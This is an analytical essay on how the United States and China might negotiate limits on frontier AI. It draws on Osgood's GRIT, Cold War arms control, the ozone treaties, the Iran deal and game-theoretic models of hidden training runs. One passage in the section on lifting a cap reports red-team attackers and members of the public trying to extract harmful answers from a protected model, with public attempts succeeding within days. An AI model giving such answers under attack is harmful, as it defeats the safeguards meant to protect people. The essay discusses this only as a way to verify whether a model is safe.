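Issue linkage makes a deal on one subject depend on a concession on another. It can work where bargaining on each subject alone would fail, because the two sides rarely care equally about every subject. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state A wants B to hold back the weights of any model that fails an agreed danger test. A would gain 9 points from this and B would lose 6, so B refuses to do it on its own. B wants to buy A's chips, but B would gain 8 points from the sale and A would lose 5, so A refuses as well. If they trade these concessions, A gains 4 points overall and B gains 2.

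Washington has ruled out, at least for now, the obvious real trade, which would involve its controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. After the September talks in New York, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said these controls were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that Beijing had wanted to reopen this subject more consistently than any other.

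Then, on the day Trump left for Asia in November, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil must apply for licences to get advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). This matters for bargaining because Bessent's Treasury leads the AI talks and also helped write the restriction that Beijing resents.

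The timing looked like pressure on Xi, but Washington also had a domestic reason to act. Tang reports that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The United States already bargains over export controls in trade talks. In the November 2025 trade truce, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. The question is whether the United States should make a similar trade for AI safety.

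The main argument for offering to ease chip export controls is that China would need a reason to accept a burdensome limit, and Beijing would value few other American concessions as much. The leverage may also shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, some of what Washington could offer is already losing its value.

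MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain an exchange of methods, and they say the United States should not even consider giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on Chinese open models. Other arguments against the trade would persuade people who do want to negotiate.

The chips could make the danger worse, because a country with more computing power can train stronger models. Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that he says are being used in cyberattacks. In the example above, if A believes that the chips would help B catch up and counts giving them up as a loss of 10 points, the swap leaves A one point worse off, so A would refuse it. The dispute is mainly about how much of China's gain from the chips would be America's loss. Someone who thinks most of it would be should oppose the trade, however good the safety commitment looks.

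A promise about testing or releases is also harder to check and easier to withdraw than a shipment of chips, which customs officers can count and the buyer keeps if the deal collapses. And if Beijing learns that it can trade cooperation on safety for concessions, it may stop cooperating without them.

Renting out computing power would avoid the problem of chips that cannot be recalled. The American government could license a Chinese company's access to a data centre in Malaysia for six months and let the licence lapse if China broke the agreement. The November rule gives Washington more control over such access, so it could make this trade easier, though nobody in the administration has proposed one. Beijing may refuse to make concessions to have a restriction removed that Washington imposed only weeks ago.

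Trading concessions across subjects has a mixed record. In October 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped Khrushchev withdraw his from Cuba. But in 1974 Congress publicly made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and emigration, mostly of Soviet Jews, fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Relations were worsening for other reasons too, but Soviet leaders plainly disliked being seen to change a domestic policy for money. Openly trading chips for safety concessions would invite the same objection in Beijing, and critics in Washington would say the president had traded away the country's security.

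### Osgood's rules for going first

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, wanted a method for governments that distrusted each other too much to bargain. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction," he told a student peace group in 1961, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961). He reasoned that rivals who copied each other's threats might also copy restraint. He cited a small example from that year, when Moscow returned airmen from an American RB-47 spy plane and Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union had stopped.

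Osgood called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In condensed form, his rules are:

1. The government takes a small step that leaves it able to defend itself and to retaliate.
2. It announces the step beforehand, with a date, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
3. It invites the other side to answer, but lets the other side choose how.
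4. It carries out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.
5. It chooses steps that are unambiguous and that the other side can check.
6. It keeps going for some time without an answer, and varies the kind of step.
7. If the other side answers, the next step is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the government resists, but no more than it needs to.

The fourth rule separates GRIT from an ordinary offer. A government risks nothing by saying "we will stop if you stop", so the statement proves little. The seventh rule keeps GRIT from becoming plain generosity. The arms-control scholar Sarah Bidgood notes that Osgood's later version, from 1980, put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

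She also passes on an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies. Each successful step leads to a bigger one, so the temptation to cheat grows. A rival that has answered five small steps honestly may still exploit the sixth, and nothing in GRIT prevents this.

### Kennedy's speech and Gorbachev's moratorium

On June 10, 1963, during the inspection deadlock, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. On July 2 Khrushchev accepted the idea of a ban that left out underground tests, and a treaty followed within five weeks. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) credits Kennedy's halt with leading quickly to the treaty.

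The sociologist Amitai Etzioni examined these months in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and found a pattern of gestures and answers much like the one Osgood had described. The pattern faded by the autumn, partly because West Germany and other allies were uneasy and the administration thought public hopes were too high. It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but somebody had sent that copy from Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the listing does not show that Kennedy read it.

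It is also hard to tell how much the speech caused. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, so they gave up little by stopping. The Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to atmospheric tests as early as April 1959, and in August 1962 the Western governments had offered one that exempted underground tests. Kennedy's step probably helped Khrushchev accept an old offer without changing his underlying attitude.

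Gorbachev tried something similar 22 years later, but the United States did not respond in kind. On July 28, 1985, he wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6, and announced it publicly the next day. He kept extending the halt until February 1987. In those 19 months the United States carried out more than 20 tests, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

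Gorbachev had kept most of Osgood's rules. He set a date, invited a response and continued without one. But the Americans were in the middle of building new weapons, and many thought Moscow had just finished its own tests. Reagan said the Soviets "don't have any more to do". Some officials suspected that the testing halt was meant to obstruct his missile-defence programme, and Soviet documents suggest they were partly right. They also remembered that Khrushchev had ended an earlier moratorium without warning in 1961. The letter looked like propaganda because it came only a day before the public announcement.

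Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium still helped revive talks about testing, and that the two governments' joint measurements of nuclear explosions in 1988 grew partly out of those talks. In February 1987, however, the moratorium would have looked like a failure.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991–92

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the largest set of unilateral nuclear cuts the United States had ever made. The country would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush said he would do this regardless of what the Soviet Union did, but he listed steps he hoped it would take too.

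Bush prepared the other side for his announcement better than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush phoned him before going on television. Eight days later Gorbachev announced matching cuts and further measures, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin responded the next day. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, says the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons, the deepest nuclear reductions ever made. A treaty would probably have taken much longer, since START, which the same two governments had signed in July 1991, took almost ten years to negotiate.

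One reading of Moscow's reply, which supports Osgood, is that Bush's step persuaded Soviet leaders that he was sincere and that they could safely follow. The speed of the reply and the way it followed Bush's list fit this reading. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev also recorded that many senior Soviet officials doubted the American offer at first and needed persuading, so they were not already determined to make these cuts.

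The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union had its own reasons for making cuts and Bush gave it a convenient moment. Officers and officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, the country was breaking up, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across it. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons for responding closely matched Washington's own. Money was another reason, as a Soviet official calculated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill add that both countries had finished their big weapons programmes and had just cooperated over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so they already trusted each other somewhat.

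These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. If Bush's gesture mattered most, a bold leader could try the same thing today. If both countries already wanted to get rid of the weapons, the method works best when restraint means giving up little. The comparison with 1985 favours the second view, because Gorbachev's earlier step failed when restraint would have meant giving up a lot for Washington. But relations were also much worse in 1985, which may also explain the failure.

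The initiatives were made quickly, but they were political promises with no inspections, and NTI says it is difficult to establish how far each country has kept them. There is still no treaty limiting short-range nuclear weapons.

A country's restraint can win over allies and businesses without persuading the rival it most concerns. In April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, because such tests leave dangerous debris in orbit. Dozens of governments made the same promise, and Sarah Erickson, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, counts 54 companies in 17 countries that endorsed it. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution that supported it.

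### Restraint in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested Osgood's ideas with students, usually in a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or compete. Often the student is unknowingly playing against a program, which lets researchers change one thing at a time, as they cannot with historical cases.

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick (1968) used a simulated arms race in which students decided how many missiles to keep and how many to turn into factories. Some students faced a program that copied their last move, and others faced one that was always slightly more peaceful than they had been. Students cooperated more with either program than with each other. The more peaceful program drew the most cooperation when it also announced its moves accurately in advance.

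Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins (1978) compared a strategy built on Osgood's rules with three others: copying the other side's moves, always competing, and cooperating on half of the moves. Osgood's strategy produced the most cooperation, both from individuals and from groups of three. The result for groups is encouraging because governments decide in groups.

Another experiment tested what happens when the generous player cannot defend itself. Students played against a program that first retaliated, to different degrees, when they penalised it, and then began sending honest promises to cooperate. Students whose penalties it had matched cooperated more at first, but the effect soon wore off, probably because the program kept its promises even when students took advantage of them.

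The experiments particularly support Osgood's rules of announcing a step honestly and resisting exploitation. But the students were playing for points and could see each move immediately. A government has to guess at its rival's moves and may wait years to learn whether it guessed correctly.

### When cheating stays hidden

Game theorists study the same problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states each choose restraint or racing. If both show restraint, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

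Repetition can change this, because a state that races in one round may lose the other's restraint in the next. How much that loss matters now depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a point in the next round. If *d* is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now.

Suppose each state shows restraint until it sees the other cheat, and then races for good. Suppose also that cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds. A cheat gets 5 points in each of those rounds and 1 point in every round afterwards. An honest state gets 3 points every time. Adding up the discounted points gives:

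- honest restraint: 3 / (1 − *d*)
- cheating: [5(1 − *dᵏ*) + *dᵏ*] / (1 − *d*)

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*dᵏ*, which means:

*dᵏ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

To each state, a point that arrives after the cheating is discovered must be worth at least half as much as a point today. The longer cheating stays hidden, the more patient both states have to be. The table also shows the result if a successful cheat is worth 11 points a round instead of 5.

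| Rounds before discovery | Lowest *d* if cheating pays 5 | Lowest *d* if cheating pays 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A hidden training run is cheating of this kind. Suppose a round is one month and the United States and China have agreed to stop large runs. If one of them starts a run in a data centre that inspectors visit, the other may find out within a month, so even a fairly impatient government would gain by complying. If the run is at an undeclared site and the other finds out only after a year, a government would gain by complying only if it valued each month at 94% or more of the month before.

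Governments may also lack patience for a reason peculiar to AI. If one side could gain a permanent lead, the game might end before the other side could punish it for cheating. If there is a 10% chance of this each month, *d* can't be above 0.9, even for a government that cares about the future as much as the present. Restraint then holds only if the other side discovers cheating within six months, or within three if the monthly chance is 20%. Governments that expect a breakthrough soon therefore need faster checks than those that expect slow progress, and they have less time to build them.

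The model leaves out a lot, including that evidence of cheating is often unclear. A state that races forever after one false alarm loses a good agreement. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments won by a simpler strategy, "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a player who cheats can return to cooperation. But if both players use it, a single mistake can trap them in repeated retaliation, so a little forgiveness helps when signals are unreliable.

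Biological weapons came close to the worst case in the table. Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the United States destroyed its stocks and later invited a Soviet minister to see a converted facility. Nixon's decision helped produce the 1972 convention. The Soviet Union signed it but continued its secret weapons programme for about two decades before admitting that the programme existed. Bidgood and Revill quote a Russian scholar's view that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, no matter what the Americans did to prove them.

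For AI, this favours starting with visible steps, such as delaying a release or publishing a rule on military use, rather than with a decision not to train a model.

### Lima and Shenzhen

The two understandings between American and Chinese leaders on military AI are parallel declarations. They look alike, but the second is much weaker.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
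| What it says | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI |
| Who reported it | Both governments, in matching published accounts | Bessent, in a television interview the next day |
| What it covers | One decision | Either "any military decisions" or only "major military actions" |
| What it leaves open | AI in warning systems and in the advice leaders receive | What "involved" and "major" mean, and whether Beijing accepts Bessent's wording |

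The Lima declaration required little of either government, since neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It can still be useful, because each government's officers can now cite it against a colleague who wants to automate too much.

Bessent described Shenzhen in the same spirit. AsiaOne quotes him as saying there is "nothing to do with competition" in the agreement. That is doubtful, because in a battle between drones, the side that waits for a human decision may lose to the side that doesn't. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the human if it suspects that the other has done so. The payoffs look more like the prisoner's dilemma than like Lima, and a declaration doesn't change them. Software can also make the human's role a formality without any visible sign, as when an officer approves 200 targets an hour and still counts as "involved".

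Washington and Beijing could improve the Shenzhen understanding without negotiating a treaty by following the example of the 1991 initiatives, in which Bush and Gorbachev named particular weapons and said what would happen to them. Each government could publish the military orders that require a human decision and say which operations they cover. Tong Zhao, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests a similar approach to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, in which governments ask Beijing what would make the promise credible instead of dismissing it. American officials could likewise ask what Xi means by keeping AI under human control.

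### Anthropic's delay and Osgood's conditions

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said it would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is an example of AI restraint, though it was a company's safety measure and not a message to Beijing. Osgood's rules help to show what such a step would need before a rival government could answer it.

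The delay easily satisfies the rule that the step be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and smaller experiments continue in the meantime. Anthropic also acted without waiting for anyone else to promise the same, and gave a rough date, as Osgood advised.

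The delay is harder to verify, because Chinese officials would probably struggle to tell six weeks of restraint from six weeks of ordinary preparation. They could also repeat Reagan's complaint about Gorbachev, since a company that pauses between two models has finished the last one and may have little to lose.

The delay had another purpose and came with no invitation for China to respond. Even with an invitation, it is unclear who should have responded. A Chinese company could have delayed its own model, but with no assurance that OpenAI or Google would not use the six weeks to get ahead. Osgood assumed that a government controlled the weapons it offered to restrain. Washington could turn a company's pause into a national step only if the other leading American developers joined it or the law required them to.

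A government that wanted to try Osgood's method with AI might therefore choose a more visible step. It could announce that from a certain date its leading developers would wait 30 days between finishing a model's safety tests and releasing it, publish the date on which each wait began, and invite China to take any comparable step. Other countries could see when models were released, and the government could end the policy after a few months if no country reciprocated. The wait would do little about models that companies use only internally. But Bidgood and Revill's cases suggest that rivals still building up their capabilities, as both countries are, rarely reciprocate when doing so would set them back a lot.

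## Agreeing in phases

A phased agreement divides a deal into stages, with later duties added or triggered once the parties have met earlier ones. It commits governments to some of the later steps from the start, whereas under Osgood's method each government decides on its next step after seeing the other's reply. Governments use phases when they cannot yet agree on the whole deal, or when they expect to know more in a few years.

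Much of a phased agreement's effect depends on what happens if the parties never agree on anything further. In some designs, the next stage never takes effect. In others, it takes effect on a set date unless a government that opposes it finds enough allies to stop it.

### Four designs

| Design | First stage | Later stages | Who can stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty with protocols | Share research and data, and keep meeting | Each protocol adds limits | Any state can stay out of a protocol, and a few large ones can make it pointless |
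| Interim deal, then a final one | Make small, reversible concessions for a fixed period | Make larger and longer-lasting concessions | Either side, by refusing the final terms |
| Steps triggered by an event or test | Carry out a listed task, or stay below a listed level | Duties written in advance begin once somebody certifies the trigger | Whoever certifies, or a party that withholds the evidence |
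| Limits on a schedule | Accept all the stages at once, beginning with a mild one | The limit tightens on named dates | A majority large enough to change the schedule, or a state that leaves |

SALT I's five-year limits on missiles were an interim deal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the successor two years late, and the US Senate never approved it.

Most agreements combine these designs. The ozone treaties began as a framework and then added a schedule. The Iran nuclear deal had an interim stage, a test carried out by inspectors and several expiry dates.

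### How the ozone treaties tightened

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light.

By 1985 governments agreed that ozone depletion needed study, but not on what to limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, as most of them already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its companies had plenty of spare capacity. Neither proposal would have required its sponsors to change much. Because the two sides disagreed, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits. It committed the parties to research, data exchange and regular meetings, and gave them a procedure for adopting protocols later.

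Governments signed the ozone convention in March 1985, two months before a British team published its discovery of the Antarctic "hole". The published results helped with the protocol that followed, not the convention, although a United Nations handbook (2018) credits discoveries about the ozone layer, including its loss over Antarctica, with prompting both.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original text, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each richer country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. The ceiling would fall to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. The final cut would happen unless two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted against it, so no government could block it alone.

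The protocol also had a procedure for speeding up the cuts. Expert panels would review the science and the available technology by 1990 and then at least every four years. The parties could adjust the size and dates of the cuts based on these reports. They had to try for consensus first, but if that failed, two-thirds of them could decide, provided they represented at least half of consumption. An adjustment bound every party, including those that voted against it, and took effect six months after the official notice, with no new ratification.

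The parties used this procedure quickly. Under the 1987 schedule, richer countries could still have consumed 80% of their 1986 level in 1996. As later adjusted, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets the ceiling at 25% from January 1994 and zero from January 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol changed the voting rule so that an adjustment needed a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Developing countries could then block a cut if they voted together. The amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, also dropped the requirement based on shares of consumption, which had favoured the biggest users.

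The parties to the Montreal Protocol have apparently never needed to vote. At a meeting in July 2026, two candidates for one committee seat made a vote likely, and an official of the Ozone Secretariat warned that it would be the first failure of consensus in the protocol's 40 years. The option to vote has probably still mattered, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to settle.

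Adding new chemicals is harder than deepening cuts to those already covered. The parties have mostly added chemicals by amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties to the amendment have met their first targets, and world consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The parties were able to use the existing framework to address a problem that the first phase had created.

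### Paying poorer states and winning over DuPont

The 1987 text let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person delay each cut by ten years. It also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring parties to ban CFC imports from them. China and India still stayed out at first because they wanted money for the switch to new chemicals. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the 1990 meeting created a fund to pay for it.

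The Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for its first three years. The parties have to refill it every three years, which lets richer countries slow a later phase without voting against it. Before the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The parties agreed on $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), a little over half of the lowest estimate.

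The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s, and it fought regulation for a decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains its change of position largely by profit. After Americans stopped using CFCs in spray cans, factories had spare capacity, and real prices stayed flat for more than ten years. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. It stopped funding the research because customers would not buy the substitutes unless governments limited CFCs. DuPont's managers also expected strict American rules, and an international limit would bind their European competitors too.

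In September 1986, DuPont publicly supported a protocol to limit CFC emissions and said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given the right incentives. But on March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a NASA panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986, probably because of CFCs, and the company promised to stop making them altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

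The freeze helped bring about the later cuts because customers who could no longer count on a growing supply of CFCs had a reason to try substitutes. Each advance in substitutes then made the next cut cheaper. AI has no obvious equivalent. DuPont could sell another chemical, which the limit on CFCs made more valuable, but a company that stops training larger models has no such replacement to sell. The leading developers might still support a cap in the first phase if it stopped rivals from overtaking them, but they would then have a reason to resist any later phase that let others catch up.

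### Iran: a first phase that worked

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The six countries feared that Iran would use its enrichment plants to make material for a bomb. For six months from January 2014, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%, install no more centrifuges and let inspectors into its main enrichment plants every day. It would also dilute half of its most highly enriched uranium and turn the rest into a form harder to enrich further.

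In return, Iran got back $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in instalments, and the other governments eased some sanctions on trade. Inspectors had to confirm progress on the dilution before Iran received certain instalments. If the talks failed, both sides could return to their earlier positions without much loss. The talks overran, and the parties extended the interim terms until they reached a final deal in July 2015.

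Under the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. It removed an unfinished reactor's core and filled it with concrete. The American government estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's "breakout time" (the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb) from two or three months to at least a year.

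Iran received the main sanctions relief only after it had finished its cuts and the International Atomic Energy Agency had confirmed them. The agency did so on January 16, 2016, and the other parties then lifted their nuclear sanctions. Later steps were to follow a schedule. Limits on centrifuges would begin to loosen after about ten years and the limit on the uranium stock after fifteen. In October 2023, the American president was to ask Congress to end sanctions permanently, while Iran's government would ask its parliament to make stronger inspections permanent.

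That last exchange never took place. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The United States fully restored its sanctions within 180 days. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, notes that he could leave so easily because the Obama administration had made the deal a political agreement to avoid needing the Senate's approval.

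Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in announced steps, hoping that the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

### The return of UN sanctions

The JCPOA's negotiators did not want Russia or China to be able to use a UN Security Council veto to protect Iran if it cheated, so they designed a mechanism that diplomats called "snapback". If a party complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

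The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its enforcement clause.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the nuclear deal, but their right to trigger snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, would expire in October 2025. That June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors. On August 28 the three governments triggered snapback, offering to extend the deadline by six months if Iran restored access and resumed talks. Iran did not satisfy them, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

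The automatic clause worked legally, but it did not restore the limits on Iran. Such a clause can reimpose the penalties a party faced before the deal, but it cannot bring back the other parties' inspectors. The deadline also pushed the Europeans to act that summer, because they would have lost the power to trigger the clause after October.

The interim deal with Iran had succeeded because each exchange was small and inspectors could check it before the next payment. In the later stages, Iran made its biggest concessions early, while the lasting American ones were years away and depended on politicians who had not negotiated the deal. The ozone parties did not have this problem, because each country's companies were adapting to the limits and had less and less reason to want them lifted. American companies, however, had gained little from trade with Iran, so few fought to save the deal.

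*AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes an AI pause modelled on the JCPOA. States would keep AI far enough below dangerous capabilities that inspectors could catch a cheat well before it reached them. The essay argues that politics brought down the JCPOA and that the breakout design was sound. That is a fair reading of Iran's compliance before 2018, but Iran's breakout time depended mostly on uranium and centrifuges, which inspectors could count. An AI developer's breakout time would also depend on its algorithms, and better algorithms could shorten it from ten months to three without additional chips.

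### What starts an inspection, and what starts the next stage

A trigger in an arms-control treaty usually starts an inspection. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their checks. An agreement gets more points if inspections happen automatically and the inspected state cannot delay or refuse them. It also gets points for how deep inspectors can go, how many kinds of check it includes, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover.

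START I, the first US-Soviet treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 59. The JCPOA scored 49 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other, scored 36. Its automatic triggers and deep access put it above the average for treaties on the most dangerous weapons.

Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave triggers extra weight, so the ranking partly reflects their judgement. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same reason and ability to demand checks. This explanation fits the American and Soviet treaties but not the JCPOA, under which only Iran had to open its nuclear sites.

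The alternative to an automatic trigger is for one state to accuse another. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found 13 provisions for checks of this kind in the same set of agreements, 9 of which assigned the checks to an international body. But states rarely make such accusations. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that such powers go unused when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual readings of computing activity trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

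That would suit the United States and China, since either could let in inspectors without admitting to anything. But the two would have to agree on what counts as unusual and how many false alarms they would tolerate. A busy data centre may look much like a forbidden training run, and a company would not want to explain its plans to inspectors every time customer demand surged.

A trigger that changes the limits themselves is a much bigger promise. The JCPOA had such a trigger, the inspectors' report of January 2016, which set off sanctions relief. It worked because Iran had a list of physical tasks, such as removing the reactor core. Most phased proposals for AI need a condition more like "make AI safe", which is a poor trigger because it isn't a specific physical task.

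### When to lift a limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke considers how such an agreement should end. In the paper's scenario, NATO's members and China have capped the computing power used to train a model. At some point they will want to raise the cap in steps, and they need a rule for when to do so. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None of them sets a test for deciding that it has achieved its purpose. They mainly have rules for a state that wants to leave before then.

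Finke judges seven ways of ending or loosening a cap by four standards: whether the condition tracks the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it (verifiability), how much freedom the approach leaves each state, and whether it has worked before.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
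| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body proposes conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

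Finke puts accuracy first, then states' freedom, verifiability and precedent. Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to write it as a rule. One candidate would be a test in which paid attackers try to make a model produce harmful answers. In a real test that Finke describes, attackers spent some 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its trigger, the parties would have raised the cap too early.

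The absence of incidents is easier to observe, but a government or company that wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. A few years without incidents from limited models would also be little evidence of what stronger ones would do.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not accept those conditions, they could agree to extend the cap by two years or else end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the parties would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

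Setting limits first and conditions later reverses the order of the ozone treaties, and Finke's reason for this is convincing. Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to spend some years on research before they limited anything, while AI could pass the dangerous point during the research. The weakness is that an extension seems to need everyone's agreement, so a country that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposed condition and wait for it to expire. Under the Montreal Protocol, the next cut took effect even if a country did nothing, whereas inaction here would end the agreement.

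Finke suggests that a chosen group of states could approve the next phase without the rest. That would prevent a small state from holding up the others. But the group would have to include the United States and China, and either could still delay approval.

### Should information come first?

No government is close to agreeing on a cap, and several experts would start with talks and data. A few days before the September 2026 meeting in New York, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It proposed five first results:

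- a line for urgent safety warnings
- a joint definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, one that would require steps to slow development
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control of AI

The governments agreed on a warning line that month. They have published nothing like the definition, which is the most useful item for a phased agreement because it could later serve as a trigger. The wording came from Chinese state television, which had asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The Americans could therefore build on a Chinese phrase, though the same broadcast demanded that the United States first prove that any rules would bind its own companies.

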